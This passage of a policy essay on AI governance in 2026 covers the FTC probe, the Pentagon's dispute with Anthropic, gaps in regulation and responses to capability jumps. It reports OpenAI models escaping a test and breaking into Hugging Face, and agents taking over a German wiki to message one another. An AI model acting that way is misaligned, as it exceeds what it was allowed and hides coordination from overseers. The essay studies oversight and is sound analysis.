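Graduated sanctions are the hardest principle to apply because they assume that everyone survives the first offence. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each break a safety rule once, and that each violation has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the sanctions prevent every repeat. Most known violations so far, including the hacking incidents of summer 2026, have been recoverable, and small penalties suit those well. For the worst risks, someone has to stop the first violation, which usually takes more power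 than a developer's peers have.

### Testing the prediction

If the shadow of hierarchy explains developers' restraint, their voluntary efforts should have followed the threat of law since 2023.

| Date | Threat of law | What developers did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Rising in the US and the EU | Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks | Yes |
| February 2025 | Falling in the US, rising in the EU | Six more companies published frameworks around the Paris summit | Only if the European threat mattered more |
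| April 2025 | Low at federal level in the US | OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky system | Yes |
| February 2026 | Low at federal level, with new law in California | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally | Partly |
| April 2026 | Still low at federal level | Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release | No |
| June 2026 | High, after the US restricted two Anthropic models | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request | Yes |
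| September 2026 | High, after a summer of safety incidents | Six companies signed the White House accord | Yes |

The prediction does fairly well, but the test is loose. Alarming events make governments more threatening and also give companies their own reasons to be careful, so threats and caution would rise together even if the threats had no effect. Mythos Preview is the best counterexample, since Anthropic gave up sales when no law required it and no such law seemed close. OpenAI is an example on the other side. Basu mentions a New York Times report that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' systems.

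The accord's wording fits the theory, as its timing does, because it mentions possible future laws. The accord also calls for outside auditors, who could provide the monitoring that the plastics scheme lacked.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

A government can also threaten companies with laws it already has. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

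On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, demanding documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Such demands gather evidence for possible litigation. On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users about its chatbot's safety. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

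The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' promises with their conduct. If so, it could enforce safety promises that no AI law covers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force that oversees the accord. In that role he asks the companies to police themselves, and he can use the FTC to investigate them if they don't.

The FTC's power over deception may lead a developer's lawyers to remove numbers and deadlines from its safety framework, because it is easier to prove that a developer broke a specific promise than a vague one. That power also does nothing about a developer that openly promises very little.

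### When the state wants fewer limits

The theory assumes that the state wants more restraint than the company does, but in early 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted less.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Chatham House notes that no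 American company had received this label before.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different law, by two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

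The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments should decide how armies use lawful tools, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a use in the middle of an operation. But the government could have bought from someone else without calling Anthropic a security risk. The label gave other developers reason to fear similar treatment if they set limits on use. On 5 June, a national security directive went beyond Anthropic and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

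Anthropic had made a rule for itself, and an outside authority punished it for keeping the rule, which is close to the opposite of Ostrom's seventh principle. The company kept the rule and went to court. In the same month as the ultimatum, it gave up its promise to pause, citing competition and weak regulation. It thus resisted direct pressure from the state more firmly than pressure from its rivals, although the two limits on military use probably burdened it much less than a pause would have.

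### A shadow from one or two states

In a polycentric order, no centre dominates the rest. This is partly true inside the United States. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits while the FTC investigated its safeguards, two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's conduct, and several states passed their own laws. This division protects companies from any one official, but it also weakens the threat of state action. Héritier and Lehmkuhl found that conflict among the authorities supervising an industry reduces their control over it.

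The imbalance is much greater across borders. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model. Chatham House recounts that the EU lost that access within days, when the US government barred foreigners from using the model. The US government can decide whether European regulators see an American developer's product at all, even though those regulators can fine the developer.

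Strong state powers do not guarantee good judgment, either. Bailey reports that anonymous officials attributed the June restrictions to Amazon's discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025.

Governance of disclosure and testing still looks polycentric, because Europe, Britain and the American states all act on their own authority. But the power to stop a developer's work lies mostly with its home country, which for most frontier companies is the United States or China. Other governments can restrict sales and access in their own territory, but they depend on those two countries to stop the work itself.

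### Would a central body do better?

A single international body might reduce the patchwork's dependence on state power. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared centralised and fragmented governance on six considerations, and later events are relevant to each.

| Consideration | Historical evidence | AI events since 2020 | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are so strong that environmental treaties avoid trade measures | The US opposed even a UN scientific panel | A central body, but only if the US joins |
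| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of environmental treaties strain small governments | Two international scientific reports overlap, and AI meetings have multiplied | A central body |
| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | The Council of Europe's AI treaty was not in force a year after it opened | Separate bodies |
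| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join | 87 countries endorsed a New Delhi declaration that required almost nothing | Separate bodies |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved patent rules to the WTO | The US and China each promoted a group of their own | A central body, if leaving it is costly |
| Coordination | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but over decades | New York aligned its law with California's, while China shares few rules with the West | Neither clearly |

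Trade talks show how a central body slows down as it gains members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

The brittleness of a centralized system may be the greater danger. Cihon and colleagues point out that a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, whereas the public failure of one flagship body could discredit later, better proposals. If most AI governance had sat in one institution that relied on American support, the US reversal of 2025 could have crippled it. The WTO's appeals body, for example, stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

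Defenders of a central body can fairly reply that these are design faults. Cihon and colleagues mention keeping an institution flexible through expiry dates, regular renegotiation and modules that members can add later. They also suggest agreements among a critical mass of countries instead of all of them. For frontier AI, a small body that includes the United States and China and handles one task, such as sharing reports of serious incidents, looks much more promising than a general AI agency. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could be a start.

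Design cannot give an AI agency the power to enforce its rules. The WTO has no police, so it authorises its members to retaliate against one another. An AI agency would also depend on governments for enforcement, especially those of the United States and China, which could most easily ignore it.

### Sovereign states without a world sovereign

Between 2023 and 2026, companies and independent experts voluntarily produced safety frameworks, tests and scientific reports. But state power was involved when companies were forced to stop doing something they wanted to do, as with Grok, Mythos 5 and chip exports. An order without a world sovereign therefore seems to need states to back its hard restraints, but to need them less for voluntary work.

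Only the Leviathan argument's case about relations between states still stands. Nobody can make the American or Chinese government use its power over developers while it fears the other. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause on AI development, which Chatham House describes as unacceptable to Anthropic's own government, the Trump administration.

The Pentagon dispute also raises a problem for solving this with a stronger authority. Hobbes explains why a common power could compel restraint, but not why it would choose to. Anthropic could at least challenge the US government in two courts and sell to other customers. A company in a dispute with a world authority might be able to do neither.

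## Risks that no body covers

A government willing to use its power over a developer still needs a rule that applies to what the developer is doing. The patchwork can fail to supply one in three ways:

- No rule mentions the risk.
- A rule mentions the risk but has no force, as with most summit declarations.
- A binding rule covers the risk but exempts the actor who matters most.

An exemption is usually the hardest of these to remove, because somebody wanted it.

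### Scoring 21 instruments against 29 risks

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), Covi Franklin looked for gaps by scoring 21 AI governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley declaration and Anthropic's scaling policy, against 29 risks. An instrument scores 0 if it does not address a risk, 1 if it only mentions the risk, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body back those provisions.

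The 609 scores (21 × 29) average 0.64. Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories. At that level, 58% of the scores were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3. "Alignment & Control" had the highest average (1.04) and "Economic & Systemic" the lowest (0.30). Nearly all the top scores went to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

Franklin argues that these gaps exist because rules cover what institutions already know how to do. Developers can run safety tests and publish the results, but responding to job losses requires labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. Company frameworks follow the same pattern, scoring highest on technical safety and very low on economic harm.

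The figures are less reliable than they look. Franklin alone assigned the scores, but published the reasoning so that others could challenge it. Franklin also chose the sample, partly for prominence, and the mean depends heavily on that choice. Adding one more vague summit declaration would lower the mean without leaving anyone less protected. The scores date from April 2026, before the European Commission could fine model developers and before Illinois passed its audit law.

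The mean also penalises bodies that specialise. Suppose three bodies each deal fully with one risk and ignore the other two:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Body B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Body C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The overall mean is 1.0, even though every risk has an enforceable rule. The mean would also be 1.0 if three bodies each mentioned every risk but did nothing about any of them.

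It would be better to look for the strongest binding rule for each risk and each developer:

coverage of developer d on risk r = highest score on r among the rules that bind d

A developer under all three bodies scores 3 for every risk, but a developer outside Body A's jurisdiction scores 0 for biological weapons, a gap that doesn't show in the overall mean.

Part of Franklin's conclusion still holds after this correction. Eight categories and 21 instruments give 168 scores, and the 2% that are top scores amount to three or four. At most four of the eight categories can contain a top score, so at least half have no instrument that covers the whole category with enforcement. Those categories could still contain an enforceable rule on a particular risk.

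CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a much larger exercise that offers some evidence of the economic gap. Researchers used an AI model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks they cover, after comparing five models with human reviewers on six documents. The least covered risks included the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and harms that arise when several AI systems interact. But the exercise measured only what documents discuss. National security was among the sectors they discussed most, yet it is also one of the areas where binding AI rules have the widest exemptions.

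### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. It reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system with both military and civilian uses does not escape the Act altogether. The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells a model commercially should therefore keep its duties for that model even if an army also buys it. The gap is widest for systems built only for armies and intelligence agencies.

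The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

The main attempt to fill part of this gap is the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

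Before the November 2026 review conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair, then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

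On 21 November the conference told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

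The existing laws of war cover part of the problem. They require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and states agree that they apply to autonomous weapons, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes. Russia and the United States argue that these laws are sufficient, but most governments at the conference thought that they were not designed for automated targeting. A commander can be punished for ordering an unlawful attack, but it is much less clear who is responsible when software picks the target and nobody intended the result.

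The 98 states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum, as states did for landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and without them a treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out the most important militaries. Even if they joined, it would cover only one military use of AI. Frontier models can also help with intelligence analysis and hacking, which the weapons talks do not address.

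### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can deploy a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). A developer can use such a model to build its successor, so a dangerous model could affect the company's research long before any customer sees it. The AI Act is unclear about whether its rules apply during this period.

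Pistillo argues that they usually do:

1. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. The duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places a model on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a company has done this once it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service.
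3. A developer normally has to build a model into a system, with tools and access to data, before staff can do much with it.
4. Most internal use therefore brings both the system and the model under the Act.

Recital 97 also contains the best objection, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say its research assistant fits this description, and the Commission could answer that research on the next model is essential to the next product. Neither side can rely on the recital alone, because recitals help courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles.

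Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models made and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which regulates small-scale experiments more lightly if they are done under controlled conditions. On his reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a system that improves a company's next commercial model would not.

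Geography may limit the Act's reach more than either exemption does. Most leading developers are American, and the Act applies only if there is some connection to Europe. Pistillo's examples of such a connection are staff in a European office using the system or its research results. If a developer keeps the system and the results in California and never releases the model, the Act probably does not apply.

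California has filled some of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, and it explicitly requires their safety frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework requirement is the clearest binding rule on internal use, though developers still write the frameworks. The EU's code also asks signatories to report how they use a model to develop other models, and treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

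General law still applies to what a company does internally. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers during an internal test, the victim may be able to sue for negligence even if the AI Act does not apply. Criminal prosecution would be harder, since computer crime laws usually require intent and the developer may not have intended the break-in. Neither negligence law nor computer crime law gives an outsider the right to inspect a model before it causes harm.

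### Open-weight models after release

The AI Act excuses developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties before release as the developer of a closed one. The gap comes after release, when other people can remove the safeguards and the developer no longer controls the copies.

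Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person who makes the model dangerous will normally have none of these duties. California's main duties would not apply to a small group either, because they cover only developers with large revenues.

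Criminal law covers some of these risks. A person who uses an altered model to hack a hospital commits the same crime as any other hacker. But the police have to identify that person, who may live in a country that will not cooperate. Prosecution also cannot undo the damage from a large attack.

Liability law could put more pressure on the original developer. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so courts may have to decide whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers is acting commercially. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

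Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose an accident causes $5 trillion of damage and the developer's total assets are worth $500 billion. The developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could pay the rest.

Nobody is close to filling this gap. A rule that applies only after a model is released probably cannot do so, because platforms can delete their own copies but others will remain. Regulators would have to act before release, which could mean forbidding developers to publish some models. That would be a loss, because open weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

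### AI as a means to power

AI could help a small group gain power in at least two ways. A company with a long lead in AI could dominate many markets and turn its wealth and information into political influence. A government could replace police, soldiers and officials with AI systems that carry out orders people might refuse.

Existing AI rules address power concentration only indirectly. The EU code's compulsory risks include harmful manipulation but not power concentration. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by casualties and property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power would not count. The AI Act bans some tools of repression, such as social scoring, but its national security exclusion can exempt security agencies from those bans.

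In Franklin's matrix, the category that includes regulatory capture and concentration among AI companies averages 0.85. This is the second-highest score, but it is still below the level at which an instrument merely mentions a risk. Franklin expects little improvement from the companies, because "no company is going to write binding provisions about its own market concentration".

Competition law is the main check on the power of AI companies. Authorities in the EU and the United States can block a developer from buying its rivals and punish it for abusing a dominant position, for example by shutting rivals out of a market. But a company may lawfully become dominant by building a better model, and competition authorities are not responsible for policing its influence over elections or ministers.

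The constitutions, courts and elections that check governments are older and stronger than any AI rule, but they have always relied partly on officials who can refuse an unlawful order. Replacing those officials with an AI system that obeys every instruction would remove some of that protection. Anthropic tried to set its own limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

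The gaps in oversight of internal deployment and open-weight models complicate the Leviathan argument. A central authority could close them by inspecting every developer and controlling every release. But these powers would also give whoever ran it a great deal of control over the most capable AI, so the authority would need strong checks.

### Economic disruption

When AI rules don't address a risk, that is weaker evidence of a gap in Franklin's lowest category than in the others. The AI Act treats AI for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, which protects people from unfair decisions but does not stop employers from replacing them. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act does little to spread the economic benefits of AI agents fairly.

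Most protection against job losses comes from labour law, taxes and welfare. EU employers must consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, and large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice. Unemployment benefits do not depend on whether a worker lost their job to AI or to a recession. A developer also cannot easily predict which of its customers will cut staff, so national governments are better placed than AI regulators to deal with the consequences.

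Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Franklin would go further and require reports on AI-driven changes in a workforce above a certain size, modelled on banks' reports of large exposures. These reports would help governments notice a problem early, although an employer can often give another reason for cutting jobs.

General law is much less reassuring if many occupations shrink at once. Welfare systems depend heavily on wage taxes, so a sudden fall in employment would reduce their income just as more people needed support. No AI rule addresses this. Governments could prepare for it, but they would have to change their tax and welfare systems before they knew how large the losses would be.

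## How decentralised governance responds to a sudden jump in capability

A new AI model can gain a dangerous ability in one round of training, which may leave governments only days to respond, whereas job losses would probably build up over months or years. Somebody then has to notice the danger, warn the people it threatens, decide what to do, contain the model and repair any damage, and no single body is responsible for all of this.

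| Task | Who can do it in December 2026 | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, safety institutes, victims of an attack | Developers own the models, and institutes mostly test by invitation. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Warning | Developers, victims, national cybersecurity agencies | Limited reporting duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, otherwise their own choice |
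| Decision | The developer, its home government, regulators in their own markets | Ownership, US export law, the AI Act |
| Containment | The developer, if the model is closed | Control of the servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Recovery | Whoever runs the damaged systems, with help from cybersecurity agencies | Responsibility for their own systems |

### Anthropic's decision in April

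Claude Mythos Preview was the first serious test of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

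Anthropic needed no legal authority to withhold its own product. Just Security pointed out that no government could have stopped a general release. The company had talked to US officials about the model, and the British institute tested it early. But all 11 launch partners were based in the United States, and the EU received no offer of access until June.

The containment had gaps. Just Security noted reports by late April that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. About a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell describes as similarly capable and much less restricted.

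### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cyber defenders.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

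| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Its control of its own product | Everyone except chosen partners and testers |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act, and a rule on foreign military intelligence | All foreign nationals |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Compliance with the directive | All users |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | A second letter, with exemptions | Everyone except Anthropic's staff and more than 100 US institutions, which regained Mythos 5 only |
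| 30 June | Commerce Department | Withdrawal of the first letter | Foreign partners still waiting for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July |

The legal basis was weaker than the speed of the response might suggest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence when its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

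It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. In three earlier opinions, the department had concluded that remote use of software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users never see the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as its release. Lawfare was more sympathetic and considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the directive a week later.

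The government and Anthropic also gave different accounts of the danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the report contained one working demonstration of an attack, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one.

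Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

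The ban covered foreign governments' experts as well as possible attackers. The British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its foreign staff lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. With several independent centres, some can keep working when another makes a mistake, but here one centre's decision stopped the others from examining the model.

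### What the two decisions show about restraint

Anthropic's decision in April does well on most of the tests of restraint. It cost the company sales, no law required it, and Anthropic kept to it after a rival's launch. Anthropic did not offer the public a model of this class until nine weeks later, after building new safeguards, as it had said it would. The British institute's published tests let outsiders check part of the company's account. But the decision restrained only Anthropic, and OpenAI's release shows that one company's restraint does little to protect the public if a competitor is less careful.

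The June directive was a hard restraint that took effect within hours, but it covered only one company's models. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release that month at the government's request, and Chinese developers faced no such pressure. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days and came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before, and if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the gain in safety was small.

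The promises Anthropic made during the talks may be the more lasting result. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government tests. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating the severity of such bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, when a government and a developer disagreed about whether a report mattered.

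Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but no such process exists yet. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily. These powers cast a strong shadow of hierarchy, but the public does not know what would trigger their use.

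### The summer intrusion

The next emergency began at OpenAI, but the first public warning came from the victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the models' hacking skills. The models that escaped were therefore the ones with the fewest safeguards.

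Mandatory reporting contributed little in the United States. Of the three state laws on AI incidents, only California's was in force, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably did not cover the intrusion. Even if it had, a report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary, so officials would not have learned how hard the escape was, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether similar incidents had happened before.

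OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, after working with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This was much more than California's law would have required, but it came nearly six weeks after the first disclosure, and OpenAI decided what to include.

Regulators mostly responded by asking questions. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission later demanded information. Soares reported that a European association of small technology companies had meanwhile described Europe's response as "silence".

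A separate case shows that a legal duty to report does not guarantee a prompt warning. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, so whether OpenAI complied depends on when it filed.

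The intrusion changed OpenAI's public position. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and California could benefit from a better law whichever mattered more.

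### The autumn attacks

That autumn, people using AI tools caused far more trouble than escaped models had. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is about eight times the earlier rate, and many of the breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide (Newsweek).

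Governments learned of these attacks mainly through ordinary cybersecurity and privacy channels. Japan could count the breaches because its privacy law requires organisations to report serious ones. Officials responded mostly with advice. The British centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

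The attacks suggest that Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos Preview was useful but limited. The British institute found that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills. If that gap held, Chinese models comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. The restriction would then have given defenders a few months to repair their software, and organisations that did not use the time would have gained little. But the autumn attacks mostly used familiar methods, so they do not show that attackers had reached Mythos Preview's level.

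### Planning for a crisis

Some researchers think governments will cooperate properly only after something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that rivalry and weak institutions currently make binding global rules close to impossible. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation, and it would briefly weaken the actors who normally block agreements. The paper calls preparing for such a moment a second-best approach.

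Its three case studies had very different results:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood the causes fairly well, and finance ministries and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.
- **The WannaCry attack of 2017.** Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed.
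- **COVID-19.** The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. It produced little lasting international machinery.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis mainly gives more power to existing institutions. They therefore want governments to draft treaties now, in separate parts that they can adopt quickly, and agree on the red lines that would trigger them. Their model is the 2016 amendment that brought hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, which was fully drafted years before governments could agree on it.

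Safety institutes would also have formal powers and funding for emergencies, and their international network would host rapid-response teams. Governments would define in advance when emergency powers begin, and courts would scrutinise those powers. Developers would build ways to shut down their systems, and rival states would set up private lines of communication.

The June directive strengthens the case for defining emergency powers in advance, because it had no published trigger and no outside review. It also considerably weakens the idea that a crisis brings countries together. Wilkinson and colleagues expect cooperation when the harm affects every major power equally, but in June the US government saw a capability that foreign rivals might exploit, and it cut off its allies too.

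Red lines are harder to prepare than the proposal implies. Governments planned at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risk but had not produced them by the Paris summit, and a red line that triggers a treaty is much the same kind of threshold with heavier consequences. The proposal for the institutes would also be hard to carry out, because China is outside their network and the American institute has been losing staff and influence.

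The argument is also somewhat circular. If crises help only where institutions are ready, governments have to build those institutions during the deadlock that is supposed to stop them from doing so. Wilkinson and colleagues can correctly reply that writing a draft is easier than signing a treaty, and the ozone amendment supports their point. But their plan would help little if the first real crisis is too large to recover from.

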